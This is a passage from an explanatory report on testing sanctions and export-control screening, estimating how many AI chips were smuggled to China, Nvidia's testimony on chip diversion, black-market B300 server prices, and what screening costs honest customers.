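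A short script can confirm that each altered name still differs from the original after cleaning. It should also compare each altered name with the rest of the list, because changing one letter can turn one listed name into another. The tester should therefore count a catch only when the alert points to the right entry. Someone who didn't write the generator should then read a random sample of each type. If a sample of 60 records contains no faults, probably fewer than about 5% of that type are faulty.

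### Invented owners and false documents

Name tests don't cover a system's ownership or shipment checks. To test the ownership checks, a firm can load invented companies into a test copy of its ownership database, with stakes above and below the legal limit.

The six fictional companies used earlier to explain the US 50 percent rule would make a small first test set. The rule blocks four of them, but software that wrongly multiplied percentages down the ownership chain would miss two of those, Corvane and Garrith. The tester can then add harder versions, in which one record spells the listed owner's name differently or a percentage is missing. When a percentage is missing, the right result is a request for information. The invented companies must stay out of public registers, where they would mislead other people's searches.

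Tests that use trade documents should cover staff as well as software. The FCA describes keeping an internal collection of sample trade documents to help staff recognise falsified ones as good practice. A tester can take the papers from a genuine order, remove the customer's details and change one fact, such as the quantity, so that it no longer suits the buyer's business. One reviewer receives the unaltered set and another the altered set. The reviewer with the altered set passes by holding the order and checking the facts with an independent source. The unaltered set shows how often staff stop honest orders.

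Few firms can have their staff review 300 altered orders. If reviewers stop all 20 altered orders in a test, the true miss rate could still plausibly be up to about 14%. These tests are therefore more useful for finding out why a check fails than for measuring how often it fails.

Invented records must not leave the firm. If a test payment in a listed person's name reached another bank, that bank could freeze the money and report the match to the government. One manager outside the tested team should keep a register of every planted record, so that staff can remove them all afterwards. It also makes sense to tell staff that tests take place, though not when, and to use the results to repair procedures rather than to punish analysts, since analysts who fear punishment for each error have a reason to escalate everything.

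Some tests have gone further and deceived outsiders. In June 2009 Kutz, in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, described to Congress a covert test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Investigators posed as buyers through an invented company. Ensign, in *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*, reports that they bought sensitive goods inside the United States and exported dummy versions to a transshipment country without detection. According to SatNews (2009), the GAO worked with foreign law-enforcement officials on the exports and briefed the relevant US agencies on the results. A private firm lacks that authority and protection, and shouldn't imitate the test.

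Academic researchers have also used false identities. With clearance from a university ethics board, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013, *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*) ran an experiment in which they asked for anonymous companies. They posed as 21 invented people and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms that set up companies, according to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. In a later experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) impersonated real Russian officials on sanctions lists and compared the replies with those they received when using harmless names that were on no list.

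These experiments take up the time of people who haven't agreed to take part, and the second also used the identities of real people. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, argue that researchers should judge the ethics of field experiments by the public good they do and by the value of holding rich and powerful institutions to account. That is a reasonable defence of independent research into banks that would otherwise go untested. It is a much weaker defence for a company that wants to know how its own bank or freight forwarder would respond, because the company can ask them to agree to a joint test.

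## How much evasion goes undetected

A firm can test its own screening system by planting disguised names and counting the misses. Nobody can do that for a whole country's trade, so researchers can only estimate how much evasion gets past every check. They have tried hardest with AI chips smuggled to China, but the high end of the most recent estimate is still more than five times the low end.

### What enforcement figures count

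Penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS credits stronger enforcement. Busier smugglers would produce the same rise, because

indictments = evasion schemes × share detected × share of detected schemes that prosecutors charge

A 45 percent increase in any one of these would explain the extra indictments. The last of these can also change for reasons unrelated to smuggling. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, unnamed insiders allege that cases "died inside Commerce".

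The figures also lag the conduct by years. Cadence paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in 2025, and its penalty was mostly for sales between 2015 and 2020. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a case generally takes four to five years. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus that it opened in the two years the auditors reviewed. The totals also mix very different crimes. Some of the people convicted in fiscal year 2025 had sent guns to Mexico.

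### Inspections abroad

BIS also checks in person how exported goods are used. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), which works out to about 135 checks each.

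The head of BIS told Congress in July that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for far more (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

| BIS enforcement unit | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case spent about 20 times the unit's 2026 budget on servers. The whole bureau had $235 million in 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Its funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but GAO found it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

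In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 10,300, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so the rate for controlled goods must be higher. But BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 checks it had approved since 2020 and left another 76 open past its own deadlines, which its managers learned from the auditors.

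The results of the checks don't give a rate of evasion either. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers did 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, and could not complete the other 94, so between 6 and 20 percent of the users checked may have broken the rules. That range doesn't apply to exports in general, because staff chose the shipments by hand, each in their own way. Most of the staff auditors interviewed did not know about or use the official guide to high-risk transactions.

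A random sample would give a better estimate. If BIS used 300 of its checks on randomly chosen controlled shipments and found that 15 had been diverted, the true diversion rate would probably be between 3 and 8 percent. Staged inspections would still lower the count, and the 300 checks would catch less diversion than 300 aimed at suspicious buyers, but these drawbacks seem acceptable because nobody has an estimate now.

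### Estimates of smuggled AI chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The researchers drew on press reports and 132 listings they found on Chinese online marketplaces. They modelled two smuggling routes, through small shell companies and through cloud companies set up as fronts, and ran the model many times with different plausible inputs.

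*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip with twice the capacity of Nvidia's H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also compares its figures with those of CNAS and of an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology.

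| Estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years, in H100-equivalents | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and part of Epoch AI's model follows CNAS's method.

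Epoch AI's median estimate would be roughly a third of China's computing power. It would be about a quarter of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The assumption that moves the total most

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity from both ends of the trade. On the resale side, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the chips each one sells, then added a share for buyers who bypass vendors. This gave a median of about 700,000. On the diversion side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, discounted them for doubtful allegations, and scaled up for smuggling that nobody has found:

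total = alleged chips × share of allegations that hold up / share of smuggling detected

The alleged smuggling totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly 90 percent of that comes from two cases, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, denies wrongdoing. Its figure is based on reporters' finding that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips were smuggled, and that between half and all of the Supermicro buyer's servers reached China.

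A simplified calculation using the midpoint of each range reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Multiplying by 80 percent, Epoch AI's general adjustment for inaccurate reports, leaves 153,000. Dividing that by its median detection rate of about 25 percent gives 610,000, fairly close to the 530,000 that its full simulation produced for this side.

| Assumption changed | Lowest total | Highest total |
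|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected, 80% to 10% | 190,000 | 1.5 million |
| Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China, none to all | 430,000 | 790,000 |
| Supermicro buyer's servers that reached China, half to all | 500,000 | 720,000 |
| Accuracy of the reports, 61% to 94% | 470,000 | 720,000 |

The detection rate affects the estimated total far more than any other input, and it has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses detection rates of 25 percent and 33 percent. Its upper limit for the rate is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note. If the rate stays fixed, every additional 10,000 H100-equivalents alleged adds 32,000 to the estimated total, though a large discovery may equally mean that investigators are now finding a bigger share.

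The resale estimate doesn't depend on that rate, so it is a useful check, but the two estimates rely on some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same chips. Averaging them narrowed the final range, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Trade records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of matching exports. If the value per chip was the same as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents moving through one country. Some of the gap may be ordinary transit trade or servers that need no licence. Documented cases add up to far less. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about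 $13.4 million, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

The evidence therefore supports "hundreds of thousands" much better than it supports 660,000.

### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia long dismissed smuggling allegations as "tall tales" and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026).

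In the first week of December 2026, Nvidia reversed its denials that its chips had been diverted to China. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) reported the change after Huang, the company's chief executive, had spent more than 11 hours answering House members in private. He then appeared to contradict himself by saying that Megaspeed was not diverting chips, according to ANI's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

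Huang still maintains that Nvidia obeyed the export rules and never knowingly diverted chips. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said he had no evidence that Megaspeed had smuggled anything, according to The Hitavada's *Jensen Huang concedes Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026). These statements can all be true, because Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, and a server can reach China without Nvidia selling to a Chinese buyer.

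"No evidence" is a weak argument, though, when a customer limits what the company can see. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (Bond and Javaid, 2026) reports Huang as saying that Nvidia learned at some point after 2024 that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. Nvidia's count of the chips it could find at those sites is also one of the two figures used to calculate the missing 50,000.

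The evidence for large-scale smuggling has gaps too. No court has tested the prosecutors' total in the Supermicro case. Megaspeed is under investigation, and a missing chip may be in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing "troubling reports" of diversion, so senators were relying at least partly on the same journalism as the researchers. Both sides now agree that smuggling happens, but they disagree about how much there is and how much Nvidia should have known.

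### What a smuggled server costs

Screening can be worthwhile even if it misses a lot, provided it makes evasion expensive. Smugglers pay for shell companies, false leases and middlemen, and they risk losing the goods or going to prison. If these expenses and risks were small, competition among sellers would keep the price of a smuggled server close to that of a lawful one. The price difference is therefore a rough measure of how hard smuggling is.

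| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | US price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | about $550,000 | 1.0 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | about $400,000 | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | | 5 to 6 |

The first two rows come from The Next Web (2026), the third from TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, and the last from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). The US prices are inconsistent, and a US price of $550,000 would make the mid-2026 ratio 2.0.

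In late 2025, a smuggled B300 server cost about the same as a legal one. This fits the high estimates of smuggling volume and suggests that checks at the time added little to smugglers' costs. Industry sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* attribute the price rise since then to the smuggling crackdown and strong Chinese demand.

Rental prices help separate these causes. 方 (2026) reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that renting a B300 in China has become nearly 10 percent more expensive since mid-November, while the US price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. A worldwide shortage would have raised both prices, so the barrier between the two markets is real. At $3 million a server, $1 billion buys about 330 servers instead of the 1,750 it bought in late 2025.

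Name screening probably explains little of the price rise. The price rose after the arrests in the Supermicro case, and again after the US cut off large-scale renting from data centres abroad. China's customs service has also contributed by freezing imports of chips that Washington had approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The November prices are also quotes. 方 reports that a Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had sold out and buyers were settling for older chips.

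A high black-market price also increases the profit for buyers who still evade screening. In the earlier example, a buyer who gained $20,000 per diverted server had to order 201 servers to profit from faking a $4 million data hall. If the gain is $2.5 million per server, two servers are enough. Sellers should therefore ask for stronger evidence as the black-market price rises, even on small orders.

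### What honest customers pay

The case against screening is that evaders are few and adaptable, so most of the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. BIS was supposed to pick the riskiest shipments for its end-use checks, but four in five of the checks related to Russia and Belarus found a compliant user. The FCA found that most firms that rescreen their customers find no listed party among them.

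Good counts of wrongly refused customers are hard to find, partly because a refused customer often never learns the reason. BIS reported 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025 but did not say how many of the detained shipments proved lawful. In the earlier bank example, if reviewers correctly clear 99 percent of the 50,000 false alarms, they still wrongly stop 500 customers, or 50 for each of the ten listed parties.

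Licensing delays are easier to measure. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 60 in 2024. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to staff turnover and the government shutdown. An honest Malaysian company that waited 62 days for a $550,000 server with eight B300 chips, and rented the same chips in the meantime at the US price, would pay about $86,000 in rent, or 16 percent of the server's price. That overstates the loss, since the company would also have paid to run its own server, but a refusal would cost it much more.

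For AI chips, the extra cost to an honest buyer who gets a licence is a small fraction of what a smuggler's customer now pays. That is a reasonable argument for strict checks on those chips, and for spending some of the money BIS has requested on faster licensing. The argument doesn't apply to a bank's name check, because there is no black-market price to show what evaders pay to get around it. Customers who lose money or an account to such a check can also often appeal only to the bank that stopped them.
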